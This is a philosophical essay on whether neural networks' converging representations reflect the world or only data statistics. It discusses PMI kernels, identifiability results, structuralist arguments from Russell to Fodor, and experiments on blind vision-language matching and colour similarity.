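Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence, one of which comes from the number of tasks. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a thousand tasks than suit ten. A network can tell day from night by brightness alone, but it must represent more than brightness if it also has to name animals and judge distances. This would explain why strong general-purpose models resemble one another more than weak ones do. It would explain why a network trained on pictures resembles one trained on text only if their tasks already had something in common. Huh and colleagues accept that systems with narrow purposes, such as predicting protein structures or keeping a car in its lane, may share very little.

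Capacity is another pressure toward convergence. If an objective has a best representation, a small network may only be able to approximate it, whereas two large networks can both reach it. Alignment should therefore rise with size. But predicting the next word and matching two crops of a photograph are different objectives, and capacity alone gives no reason to think that they have the same best representation.

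The remaining pressure towards convergence is simplicity. Two networks can give the same answers and still work differently inside. Huh and colleagues suggest that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, and larger networks more strongly so, which leaves fewer possible internal arrangements. What counts as simple presumably depends on the architecture, so some of the agreement could reflect a common design. But a common design could not match a picture of a lighthouse with the right caption unless the match came mostly from the data.

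These pressures would narrow the range of possible representations even if the one that remained stood for nothing, and even if people had invented all the tasks. Huh and colleagues also mention a sociological pressure, which is that researchers often want systems that resemble human beings and prefer designs that suit the available hardware.

### A kernel built from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world to explain what models might be converging on. This world contains a sequence of events, Z, and each event produces observations such as a picture and a word. They assume that observation is one-to-one, meaning that every event has exactly one picture and one word, and no two events share either. Two observations co-occur if they fall within the same short window of time.

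The learner in this world is contrastive. It receives pairs of observations, some of which really co-occurred and some of which are random, and it learns vectors whose inner product indicates which sort of pair it has. The best score for any pair is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real, which works out as

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + c

The denominator is the probability that a and b would co-occur by chance. The logarithm of the ratio is their pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is positive when a and b co-occur more often than chance and negative when they co-occur less often. The constant c depends on the proportion of real pairs in training.

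Let a be a sighting of a spaniel, b a terrier and c a lighthouse. Each co-occurs with itself with probability 0.2. The probability of a with b is 0.15, of a with c 0.03 and of b with c 0.02, in each order, so the whole table adds up to 1. Adding along the rows gives P(a) = 0.38, P(b) = 0.37 and P(c) = 0.25. By chance, a spaniel would precede a terrier with probability 0.38 × 0.37, or about 0.141. The actual figure of 0.15 is 1.07 times as high, and the natural logarithm of 1.07 is about 0.06. The other entries follow in the same way:

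| PMI | Spaniel | Terrier | Lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.33 | 0.06 | −1.15 |
| Terrier | 0.06 | 0.38 | −1.53 |
| Lighthouse | −1.15 | −1.53 | 1.16 |

In vectors with these inner products, the spaniel is 0.76 from the terrier and 1.95 from the lighthouse, and the terrier is 2.15 from the lighthouse. The constant does not affect these distances because it cancels out.

Replacing each event with its picture, or with its word, leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. For example, the pictures of the spaniel and the terrier co-occur with probability 0.15, as the events do. A learner trained only on pictures therefore has the same best kernel as one trained only on words.

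Not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is "smooth enough", but this condition is strict. In a world of 1,000 equally common events where the least associated pairs co-occur at a tenth of the chance rate, it requires all pairs of different events to co-occur at rates within about 1% of one another. That leaves hardly any similarity structure to learn. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three sightings have suitable vectors even though they violate it, since spaniels and terriers co-occur more often than chance. Realistic worlds may have suitable vectors too, but the proof does not show that they do.

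### When captions merge events

The argument depends more on the one-to-one assumption. If the caption writer uses "dog" for both spaniels and terriers, "dog" co-occurs with itself with probability 0.7 and with "lighthouse" with probability 0.05 in each order. The PMI is then 0.22 for "dog" with itself and −1.32 for "dog" with "lighthouse", while the PMI for "lighthouse" with itself stays at 1.16.

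In the vision model, the pictures of the spaniel and the terrier are still 0.76 apart. Their captions are the same word, so the distance between them in the language model is 0. Both captions are 2.01 from "lighthouse", close to the corresponding distances in the vision model, so the broad division between the dogs and the lighthouse remains.

More captions of this kind would not bring the difference back. If spaniels and terriers never co-occurred, and each co-occurred with itself with probability 0.35, the captions would have the same statistics. Identifying the event takes 1.56 bits on average, and the caption supplies 0.81 of them. Huh and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest that alignment can rise only as far as the information shared by the two kinds of input allows. People also describe one scene in many ways, so a single event can have many captions. Photographs and captions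 therefore never meet the theorem's conditions for exact agreement, and a coarser agreement is roughly what one would expect.

### What the theorem implies about the world

The derivation uses only the table of probabilities, not the fact that *a* is a spaniel. Since Huh and colleagues allow an event to be just an index of observations, *a* could equally be a catalogue number that links a picture to a word. The theorem therefore establishes that two learners who receive the same co-occurrence table in different notations will arrive at the same kernel, which strongly supports the statistics reading.

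The one-to-one assumption also makes the distality problem, the problem of choosing between the links in a causal chain, as severe as it can be. If every event has exactly one picture, the pictures have the same co-occurrence statistics as the events, so the kernel fits both perfectly and gives no reason to prefer either. Without the assumption, the kernel can fit one link better than another, but this does not help the world reading. In the merged-captions example, the language model's kernel fits the captions and not the events.

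The theorem explains why pictures and words have similar statistics, since the same events produce both. But the statistics reading already allows that the world causes these regularities. In the idealised world, agreement is certain whether or not any state has determinate content, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If real models closely resembled the contrastive learners, their agreement would not support the world reading over the statistics reading.

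In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) reach a compatible conclusion through philosophical argument. They think text, vision, audio and brain recordings probably share a robust structure, but that this doesn't justify claiming that models have reached a fundamental level of reality. The structure might come from the methods that turn data into vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions peculiar to life on Earth.

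### Objects and their attributes

It is far from clear that PMI explains the agreement between real models. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise several objections in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Different datasets may have different PMI tables. A table for billions of items would also have to be simple enough to compress into vectors of at most about 4,000 numbers, and they know of no evidence that it is. Many contrastive models adjust a setting called the temperature during training, which changes the best solution. It is also unclear how PMI relates to models that are not contrastive. This objection is perhaps the most serious, because much of the evidence for convergence comes from language models that predict the next word.

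They propose that models share a set of relations between objects and attributes. In their account, the vector for an object X is

f(X) = A × (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

Here Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the object has. It is the same for every model, and it is not the Z of the idealised world. M(X) contains the weight that a particular model gives to each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A contains the model's own vector for each attribute, and η is error. If the attribute vectors are nearly at right angles, the inner product of two objects is roughly a weighted count of the attributes they share. A lighthouse and a church tower share many attributes, so they should be near each other in any good model, but how near depends on the weights. This would explain the finding that models agree on neighbours more reliably than on distances.

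To test the proposal, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary, in this case one of 16,384 entries. They compared 30 sets of representations from text, image, multimodal and language models. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours was usually higher for the rewritten vectors than for the originals, especially between models of different kinds.

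This result is useful for finding determinate content, because a dictionary entry is a better candidate than a whole kernel for a state that stands for one property. However, the equation assumes the attributes instead of deriving them. An entry that responds to dogs and to horses in poor light would count as an "attribute" just as much as one that responds only to dogs, if other models had learned it too.

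Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. As words get rarer, agreement falls roughly in line with one over the square root of their frequency, as it would if the disagreement came from sampling error. This pattern is expected whether seeing a word more often improves the models' estimates of the world or their estimates of the text.

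### How far outputs fix internal states

Talk of pressures assumes that models which perform alike will end up alike inside. Identifiability theory examines this assumption by asking how far a model's outputs determine its internal vectors. In many classifiers and language models, the probability of an output y given an input x depends on an inner product:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(⟨f(x), g(y)⟩)

The vector f(x) represents the input, and g(y) represents a possible answer. Multiplying the second entry of every f(x) by ten and dividing the second entry of every g(y) by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem showing that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their inputs and answers are varied enough, then an invertible linear map turns one model's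 vectors into the other's. This map may rotate, stretch and shear the vectors. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that the corresponding results for contrastive learners are tighter and allow the two models' vectors to differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

The difference matters because a rotation preserves a kernel and a stretch doesn't. In the tiny vision model from the beginning, dog is at (2, 1), wolf at (2, 0) and truck at (0, 1), so the dog is 1 away from the wolf and 2 away from the truck. Multiplying the second entries by ten moves the dog 10 away from the wolf but leaves it 2 away from the truck. Its nearest neighbour is now the truck, although the model's outputs need not have changed.

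Even if a theorem shows that training recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation, it does not settle what each axis represents. Suppose the data depend on two hidden variables, an animal's size and its tameness. One axis may then carry size plus tameness and the other size minus tameness. A simple readout could still recover either variable, but the theorem gives no reason to say that a particular axis stands for size.

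Models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs guarantee much less than equal ones would. They construct two models that arrange the same classes in different orders, then make both increasingly confident. In their simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the models' output distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the models' internal vectors never rose above 0.001, out of a maximum of 1. Both models give almost all the probability to the same answer but differ in which wrong answers come close to it. Those wrong answers have such small probabilities that this difference barely affects the divergence.

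Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained small image classifiers. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses, although their test losses were nearly equal (1.19 and 1.18). However, the models had only two dimensions in which to arrange ten classes, and their outputs were not especially close. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations and varied less from run to run, which is consistent with the capacity hypothesis. The researchers also define a stricter distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so differences on unlikely answers matter more. A small enough value of that distance does guarantee similar representations. Good performance on many tasks is therefore not enough by itself, and the models may also have to assign similar probabilities to wrong answers.

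Murphy and Brostow ask why real models nonetheless differ by approximately a rotation. For each word, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. Part of their answer is that these models rescale each internal vector to a standard length before using it, so stretching the space would change the outputs. This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. They conjecture that the shared world explains the match, and leave the tests to others.

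They also compared how different families of language models arrange these directions, and found a CKA of 0.78 in late layers. When they removed what PMI and a standard set of word vectors could predict, the CKA fell only to 0.72. Pairwise co-occurrence, at least as they estimated it, therefore leaves much of the agreement between language models unexplained. But word order and longer contexts are also statistics of text, so the remaining agreement is not automatically evidence for the world reading.

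### Convergence from the training process

If many internal arrangements produce equally good outputs, the training process may select among them. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove a result of this kind for deep linear networks, in which every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a random sample of the data. The randomness and the finite size of the steps act like a mild penalty on large gradients. Ziyin and Chuang show that most solutions with the lowest error are not aligned with one another, but those with the smallest penalty all are, up to a rotation and a change of scale. They analyse a loss that approximates this training method, not the steps themselves. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, set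 out the wider theory, in which such "entropic forces" shape what networks learn.

Suppose two networks with one hidden layer must reproduce a pair of equally variable numbers, but the second network receives the second number multiplied by three. Under the penalty, both hidden layers end up representing the two numbers at the same scale. If training instead uses weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and takes steps so small that the effect of randomness vanishes, the second network's hidden layer stretches the second number by √3, or about 1.7. The two networks then differ in which inputs they place close together.

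None of the three pressures causes this convergence, because all the solutions compute the same function and neither network has to perform many tasks. The result is also fragile, and Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break it, including weight decay, differences in the data and a change in how the targets are encoded. Vision and language models usually have different targets, so the proof doesn't cover comparisons between them, which matter most here. Bangachev and colleagues object that the result makes every layer the same up to rotation and scale, so depth would serve no purpose. The result is therefore a weak explanation of agreement in real models, but it shows that training can produce strong agreement that the task doesn't require. That agreement still depends on the data, because the proof assumes that both networks have the same targets and that an invertible matrix converts one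 network's inputs into the other's.

### Agreement from matching pairs

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, attribute convergence to the pairs of observations that a model learns to treat as alike. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar vectors to two "views" of something, while an extra term in the training objective stops it from giving everything the same vector. Their theorem again assumes a finite set of world states and one-to-one observations. If a picture model and a text model pair up the same states with the same probabilities, they are solving the same problem with different kinds of observation. If that problem's solution is unique up to a rotation, the models' representations must match up to a rotation. When their pairs differ, the theory limits how far apart the representations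 can be.

A second version of the theory drops the assumption that each state has only one picture. A photograph also reflects its viewpoint, and a caption reflects its writer's choice of words. Balestriero and LeCun call these features nuisance, and they prove that a model trained on independent observations of related scenes learns to ignore them. A model trained on two crops of one photograph may not learn to ignore viewpoint, because both crops share it. They argue that predicting the next word has the same problem, since the beginning of a document and its continuation share a style.

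Their experiments support the emphasis on pairs. On the Wikipedia captions from the original study, a text model trained on well-chosen pairs reached a neighbour score of 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while a model trained to predict the next word on the same collection of texts reached 0.111 only after 900 million. After 900 million samples, the model trained on pairs scored 0.184. It has 109 million parameters, yet it scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times its size, which scored 0.154. The comparison with Qwen is weaker evidence because the small model learned from texts that accompany pictures on the web.

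Of the mathematical results, this one comes closest to supporting the world reading. A model that assigns the same vector to many different photographs of a scene represents the scene rather than the pixels, which deals with part of the distality problem. But the "state" in the theorem is whatever the paired observations have in common. If the pairs are captions of the same photograph, the state could just as well be the photograph as the scene in front of the camera. Someone also has to choose which observations to pair, and that choice determines much of what the model will treat as the same thing.

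### Circles, chords and stars

In a few cases, researchers can predict the shape of a representation from the statistics of text. For example, language models arrange the months in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from a symmetry in how often months co-occur in text. The frequency depends mainly on how far apart two months are in the year, so January and February co-occur about as often as November and December.

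An example with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose the kernel entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these inner products, and they lie at equal intervals round a circle. For twelve months, the main coordinates are cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), where m is the number of the month. Faster waves add ripples, and the size of each wave follows from how co-occurrence declines with the time between months. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested the prediction on word vectors from a sample of Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 after they shuffled the months.

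Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry that paired two months from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, so the circle does not depend on months appearing together. Their explanation is that the time of year affects much of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and words such as "beach" show the reverse. A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but number words were not. The researchers also prove that deleting a few entries makes little difference when a hidden variable influences many words. This partly answers the objection that PMI tables may be too complicated to compress, at least for variables that affect as many words as the seasons do.

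This gives the world reading some support. The best explanation of a pattern spread across thousands of words is a real feature of the world, the time of year, and the geometry mirrors it. Under theories of structural correspondence, that match would be at least a candidate for content. But the same circle appears in simple word-vector models that learn only from co-occurrence, so the statistics claim predicts it in large language models too. Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle, although the week is a human convention.

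Storan and colleagues extend the mathematics to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, how often chords occur together changes little if one transposes the music or turns major chords into minor ones by inversion. From this symmetry, which comes from the way Bach composed, they predict that chord vectors will reproduce the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related. The prediction matches the vectors they computed with a cosine of 0.98.

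They then used only word co-occurrence in four old astronomy books, about 131,000 tokens in all, to place celestial objects on a sphere. The average cosine with the objects' true positions was 0.55. They found a sharper version of the same pattern in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. The text therefore preserves some information about distant objects. But the celestial sphere records only a star's direction from Earth, not its distance, so two neighbours on it may be hundreds of light years apart. Ramidi and Scharp worry that shared structure could be local in this way. Astronomers in another planetary system would see different stars side by side, and a model trained on their books would learn a different sphere.

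## Whether similarity structure alone fixes what is represented

Language models recover patterns of distances from text, such as the arrangement of the months in a circle and of the stars on a sphere. Theories of structural correspondence treat such a pattern as a candidate for content. On a stronger view, content consists entirely of such patterns, so a state represents dogs because its distances from the model's other states match the similarities between dogs and everything else. If this were right, alignment scores would come close to measuring shared content directly, because they compare similarity structure. Philosophers found a serious problem with this view long before anyone could test it on a neural network.

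### Why structure is cheap

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure. We can infer that the causes of our perceptions are related to each other in the same pattern as the perceptions themselves, but not what those causes are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that knowing only the world's structure amounts to knowing only how many things it contains. In logic, a relation is just a list of which things go with which, so any collection with enough members has a relation of any given pattern. Russell wrote back and conceded the point.

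Distances do not fix what is represented either, if any assignment of numbers counts as a distance. Suppose a network has three states, with a distance of 1 between a and b, 2 between b and c, and 3 between a and c. We can stipulate that a teapot is 1 from the Moon, the Moon is 2 from the number seven, and the teapot is 3 from the number seven. The distances between the network's states then match these exactly.

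Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), is about what words refer to. Suppose Rex the dog and a certain lighthouse are partners, and everything else is its own partner. Now let "Rex" name the lighthouse, and let "barks" apply to anything whose partner barks. "Rex barks" is still true in exactly the same circumstances. If we adjust every other name and predicate to match, the same goes for every other sentence, so no pattern of true sentences can show that "Rex" names the dog.

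Both arguments rely on freedom to choose the relations as well as the things. Much of that freedom disappears if we hold a real relation fixed. Suppose three villages lie along a straight road, with Ashby 1 kilometre from Barton, Barton 2 kilometres from Clayton, and Ashby 3 kilometres from Clayton. There are six ways to pair a, b and c with the villages, but only pairing a with Ashby, b with Barton and c with Clayton preserves all three distances.

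If the distances are 1, 2 and 2 instead, two pairings fit, because Ashby and Barton are both 2 kilometres from Clayton and swapping them leaves every distance unchanged. Such a rearrangement is called a symmetry. Putnam's shuffling works for any rearrangement because he lets the predicates change along with the names, but with the distances fixed, it works only for symmetries.

This settles which village each state would stand for if the states stand for villages, but not whether they do. The gaps between Monday, Tuesday and Thursday are also 1, 2 and 3 days, and only one pairing of states with days fits them. A structure with no symmetries can fit one domain in a single way and fit many other domains just as well. We therefore have to ask separately which matching is right within a domain and which domain the states are about.

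David Lewis answered Putnam in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argued that some properties are more natural than others because the things that share them resemble one another. Barking dogs, for example, resemble one another in a way that the members of a group made up of barking dogs and a lighthouse do not. Lewis held that, other things being equal, a word refers to the more natural candidate. Putnam had objected in advance that any such condition would be just more theory, as open to reinterpretation as the rest. Lewis replied that the condition is a constraint the right interpretation has to satisfy, whether or not anyone states it, rather than another sentence to be interpreted.

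This seems a good answer to the teapot, since the distances we stipulated for it do not reflect any real resemblance. It is less helpful with villages and weekdays, because kilometres and days both measure something real. It may help least with the candidates that matter most here, which are dogs, photographs of dogs and the word "dog". These are all fairly ordinary kinds of thing, and Lewis reserved perfect naturalness for the properties of fundamental physics. The distances inside a network also need to be real features of it rather than products of how we describe it, and the identifiability results showed that a model's outputs do not always fix them.

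### State-space semantics

The same dispute arose over neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in a network's activation space, which has one axis for each artificial neuron. On his view, a concept's content depends on where it lies relative to other concepts. In a network that recognises faces, for example, similar faces produce nearby points, and the network's concept of a particular person is a region among those for other people. Churchland hoped that this theory, called state-space semantics, would explain how two people with different brains could have similar concepts.

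Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked Churchland's proposal in *Holism* (1992), arguing that a position means nothing without axes. If one network has three neurons in the relevant layer and another has five, there is no answer to whether (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) is the same place as some list of five numbers. Human brains surely differ in this way too. We could compare two people's spaces if we knew that an axis in each measured brightness, say, but then we would already have assumed that the axes share a content, which the theory was supposed to explain. Limiting the axes to sensory qualities would give everyone roughly the same ones, but it would also commit Churchland to something like the old empiricist view that concepts such as *uncle* are built out of sensations.

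In *Content and cluster analysis* (2000), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way around the problem of axes. They trained small networks to sort colours into categories from measurements of reflected light, varying the input encoding and the number of hidden-layer neurons. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden-layer patterns for every pair of colours, then correlated these distances between networks. They could compare networks of different sizes because the number of distances depends only on the number of colours. Networks with different sizes and input encodings had similar distances. The method is essentially what neuroscientists named representational similarity analysis (RSA) several years later.

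Churchland, who knew of this work before its publication, took it to answer the challenge. It does answer the objection that spaces with different numbers of dimensions cannot be compared. But Fodor and Lepore argued in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that a measure of similarity is still not a theory of meaning. A theory of meaning must settle what a concept applies to and when a thought is true, and similarity alone does not seem to settle either. The disjunction problem arises again here, because two networks' "dog" states can occupy corresponding positions whether or not they apply to a horse in poor light.

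Fodor and Lepore seem to have the stronger argument on this point. Laakso and Cottrell showed that networks can share a similarity structure, but they did not rely on that structure alone. They knew which patterns to compare because they had given every network the same colours, and they knew that the inputs came from colours because they had chosen them.

Relational views of content nonetheless remain popular. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning because meaning arises from conceptual role, which is defined by the relationships between internal states. Ramidi and Scharp hold that a vector carries semantic information only in relation to the other vectors around it. Such relations are plausibly necessary for a vector to have content, but it does not follow that they are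 sufficient.

### Relations that do work

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has defended a way of taking this step. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), he, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues compare language models with brain scans and reply to Newman's objection. They point out that it applies only to the claim that some relation or other exists, while their comparison specifies the relation in advance as being a nearest neighbour, in both the model and the brain. They add that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the distances, an idea they trace to Rudolf Carnap.

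Specifying the relation answers Newman's objection and makes a match between two systems a substantive finding. But many kinds of things have nearest neighbours, including villages and weekdays. A match between a model and a brain therefore shows that their representational vehicles have the same similarity structure, but not what those vehicles represent.

Appealing to the work that similarity structure does is more promising, because a system's use of the distances between its representations might connect them with one domain rather than another. Li and colleagues give the examples of translating words between languages and matching words with images. But in these cases, researchers are using a similarity between two separate models. Evidence that a single model depends on its own distances would support a claim about content. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational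 content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) makes that kind of exploitation a condition on representation. Even so, a language model's task is to predict text, and if the distances between its states for the months help it do that, they might help because they mirror the calendar or because they mirror patterns of words.

### Matching images with words blindly

If structure can at least settle the matching within a domain, it should be possible to pair two models' states without any examples of correct pairs. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested this a year before the attempt to rotate pictures onto captions. They began with collections of photographs in ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. A vision model gave them an average vector for each category of photograph, and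 a language model gave them an average vector for each name. They then looked for the matching π that minimises

Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Yπ(i)π(j))²

Here X holds the distances between the categories in the vision model, Y holds the distances between the names in the language model, and the sum covers every pair of categories. If the distances between the villages are 1, 2 and 3, the correct matching has a total mismatch of 0. Swapping Ashby and Barton leaves the distance between them unchanged but exchanges the 2 and the 3, so the mismatch is 1 + 1 = 2.

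Ten categories can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to find the best matching with certainty. Most of the vision models did better than the 10% expected from random matching. DINOv2 did best, reaching 80% on one collection and 100% on another. With a different language model, it scored about 79% on the second collection. A vision model's training method also seemed to matter more than its size, which doesn't fit well with the idea that capacity drives convergence.

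This success is informative because it rules out many symmetries. In the evenly spaced circle of months, turning the circle by any number of months or reflecting it preserves every distance, so 24 matchings fit equally well. A method that chose among them at random would get one month in twelve right on average, the same as if it had ignored the distances. The arrangement of the ten categories is evidently less symmetrical, and the two models share enough of it to identify most of the pairs.

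The correct matching doesn't always stand out by a wide margin. In one comparison, the best matching had a mismatch of 0.32, against 1.81 for a random one. A fast approximate method found a matching with a mismatch of 0.55, but it labelled only 38% of the categories correctly. Mostly wrong matchings can therefore fit fairly well, and modest disagreement between two models might make a wrong matching the best fit.

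Accuracy fell as Schnaus and colleagues added categories. For their larger tests, which used up to 100 categories, they used the true pairing to select the subsets on which the vision and language models agreed most. Some sets of several dozen categories then gave accurate matches, but an arbitrary set of the same size might not. Koepke and colleagues argue that results across this line of research come from restricted settings and do not scale to realistic collections of pictures and text. The coarse results of the later test on individual pictures and captions suggest that they are right about existing methods.

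In a further control, Schnaus and colleagues shuffled a growing share of correctly paired pictures and captions. The agreement between the vision and language models fell steadily, as it should if corresponding items have similar distances. But it also fell steadily, from a much lower starting point, when they replaced the vision model with an untrained network or with the raw pixels. They suggest that photographs of related things have similar colours, as when pictures of farm animals contain a lot of green grass. So a little of the match between vision and language doesn't depend on training the vision model. That part could be a match between words for animals and patches of green, and we can't tell from the distances alone whether it is.

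### Translating between text models

Matching is much more precise when both models process text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built vec2vec, a system that translates one model's vectors into another's. It learns from a million vectors from each model, but the two sets come from different passages, so the training data contain no correct pairs.

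The system passes both models' vectors through a shared space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them hard to tell apart. This alone would permit a translation that matched the overall distribution of vectors but mixed up which text each one stood for. Jha and colleagues therefore also required that a vector translated into the other model's space and back end up close to where it started, and that translation preserve the similarities between pairs of texts. When they dropped either requirement, accuracy fell to about zero.

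In tests on batches of 8,192 texts, the system's translated vector was closest to the correct target 82% to 100% of the time for text models built on different base networks. A conventional matching method got almost none of these right, even though it was given the list of possible targets. Direct comparison of distances had missed a shape the models shared, so failure to find a match is weak evidence that no match exists.

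The results also have limits. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. With 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, accuracy was about 1%. On hospital records, which differ a lot from the question-and-answer text used in training, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for models with different base networks. For translation to and from CLIP's text vectors, it ranged from 0% to 72%.

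Jha and colleagues describe their findings as support for a "strong" platonic representation hypothesis, on which models with the same objective and the same kind of data converge so closely that unpaired translation is possible. The restriction to the same kind of data allows this stronger claim but makes it less relevant to what the models represent. All the models had learned from text, so a detailed shared structure is about as likely on the statistics claim as on the world claim. The system can carry enough information about documents from one model to another to reveal some of the contents of as many as 80% of a set of company emails. But the translation would work equally well whether this information was about people and invoices or about the words in the emails.

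### Colours

Colour is a good test for matching because people can report how similar they find two colours. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected these judgments for 93 colours and found that the similarity structures of different groups of people with typical colour vision align without any labels. The result bears on whether one person's experience of red could be another's experience of green.

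An earlier paper by some of the same researchers set language models the same problem. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the difference between every pair of the 93 colours from 0 to 7. The prompts identified the colours by their hex codes, the six-character codes that web designers use. For comparison, the researchers computed distances in RGB, which describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, and in LAB, a colour space designed to approximate human perception. They then compared each structure with the average ratings of 426 people with typical colour vision, once by ordinary correlation and once by blind matching:

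| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get about 1.1% right. LAB correlates with human judgments almost as well as GPT-4 does, but its matching is close to chance. Computing the correlation requires knowing which colour is which, and the result can be high even if two structures agree only on the broad divisions. Blind matching needs the finer irregularities that distinguish one arrangement of the colours from all the others. Blind matching can also be too strict, because it counts near misses as complete failures. For GPT-3.5, it paired many colours with close neighbours of the correct answer.

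GPT-4's striking score is based on its answers. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to the model's internal vectors, and they note that its internal representations of colour may or may not resemble ours. The human participants and the training text probably also shared a language and culture, which may have raised the score.

GPT-4's similarity structure matches the colour judgments of English speakers far better than it matches LAB or RGB, the two formulas for colour that the researchers tried. If fit alone decided which domain a structure represents, GPT-4's answers would seem to be about how people judge colours. Perhaps they are, since a great deal of text records such judgments. But people's ratings also fit one another very well, and few philosophers would conclude that a person looking at a tomato sees only how people judge tomatoes.

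### How a few examples choose a domain

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, more directly separated a structure from the things it applies to. They tested GPT-3 and four smaller models, all now outdated, using a list of 367 colour names with their RGB codes. They gave each model the codes and correct names of a few colours, mostly basic colours and shades of red, then asked it to name another colour, such as navy blue, from its code.

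GPT-3 might have memorised the colour codes from web pages. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that "red" was paired with the code of a very different colour but the distances between the named colours stayed the same. They also tested a random assignment of names to codes, which did not preserve those distances. The correct name was among GPT-3's three most likely answers 34% of the time with the true codes, 36% with the rotated codes and 13% with the random ones. The smaller models showed little or no such contrast. The scoring was generous, since the answer "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

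Philosophers have drawn fairly strong conclusions from experiments of this kind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain the success with rotated codes, and that GPT-3 had probably learned the structure of colour space. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) cites work on colour and direction as evidence that language models meet the structural condition on representation. It seems right to infer that GPT-3 relied on a learned structure for at least some of its answers.

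The same result makes it harder to say that the structure has a fixed subject matter. GPT-3 applied its colour words about equally well to the true codes and to three rotated versions, and only the examples in the prompt determined which version it used. Patel and Pavlick compare this to a person lost in a wood, who can work out where south is once someone points north. If the guide points the wrong way, the lost person will be wrong about south too, even though they understand how the directions are related.

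A few known pairs also help with matching between pictures and words. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation of early word learning in which the learner must match two new words to two new pictures. The learner compares each new word's similarities to known words with each new picture's similarities to the corresponding known pictures. It matched correctly about 80% of the time with about 21 known pairs, and about 90% of the time with 83. The known pairs link the two similarity structures at a few points, and the learner uses distances from those points to match new items.

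### Why the best fit cannot be the content

The blind methods aren't given known pairs, but researchers still choose both collections. Schnaus and colleagues gave their method ten categories of photograph and their ten names. Jha and colleagues assumed that both sets of vectors came from English text. Success shows that a structure has few symmetries within the chosen domain and that two systems share it closely enough for the method to find the correct matching, but it doesn't show that the states represent that domain.

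One could also use structure to select the domain, by running the matching on many candidate domains and keeping the one with the smallest mismatch. For a large and irregular structure, this would probably eliminate most of the absurd candidates. Three distances fit villages and weekdays equally well, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the distances between 93 villages fitted those between 93 colours.

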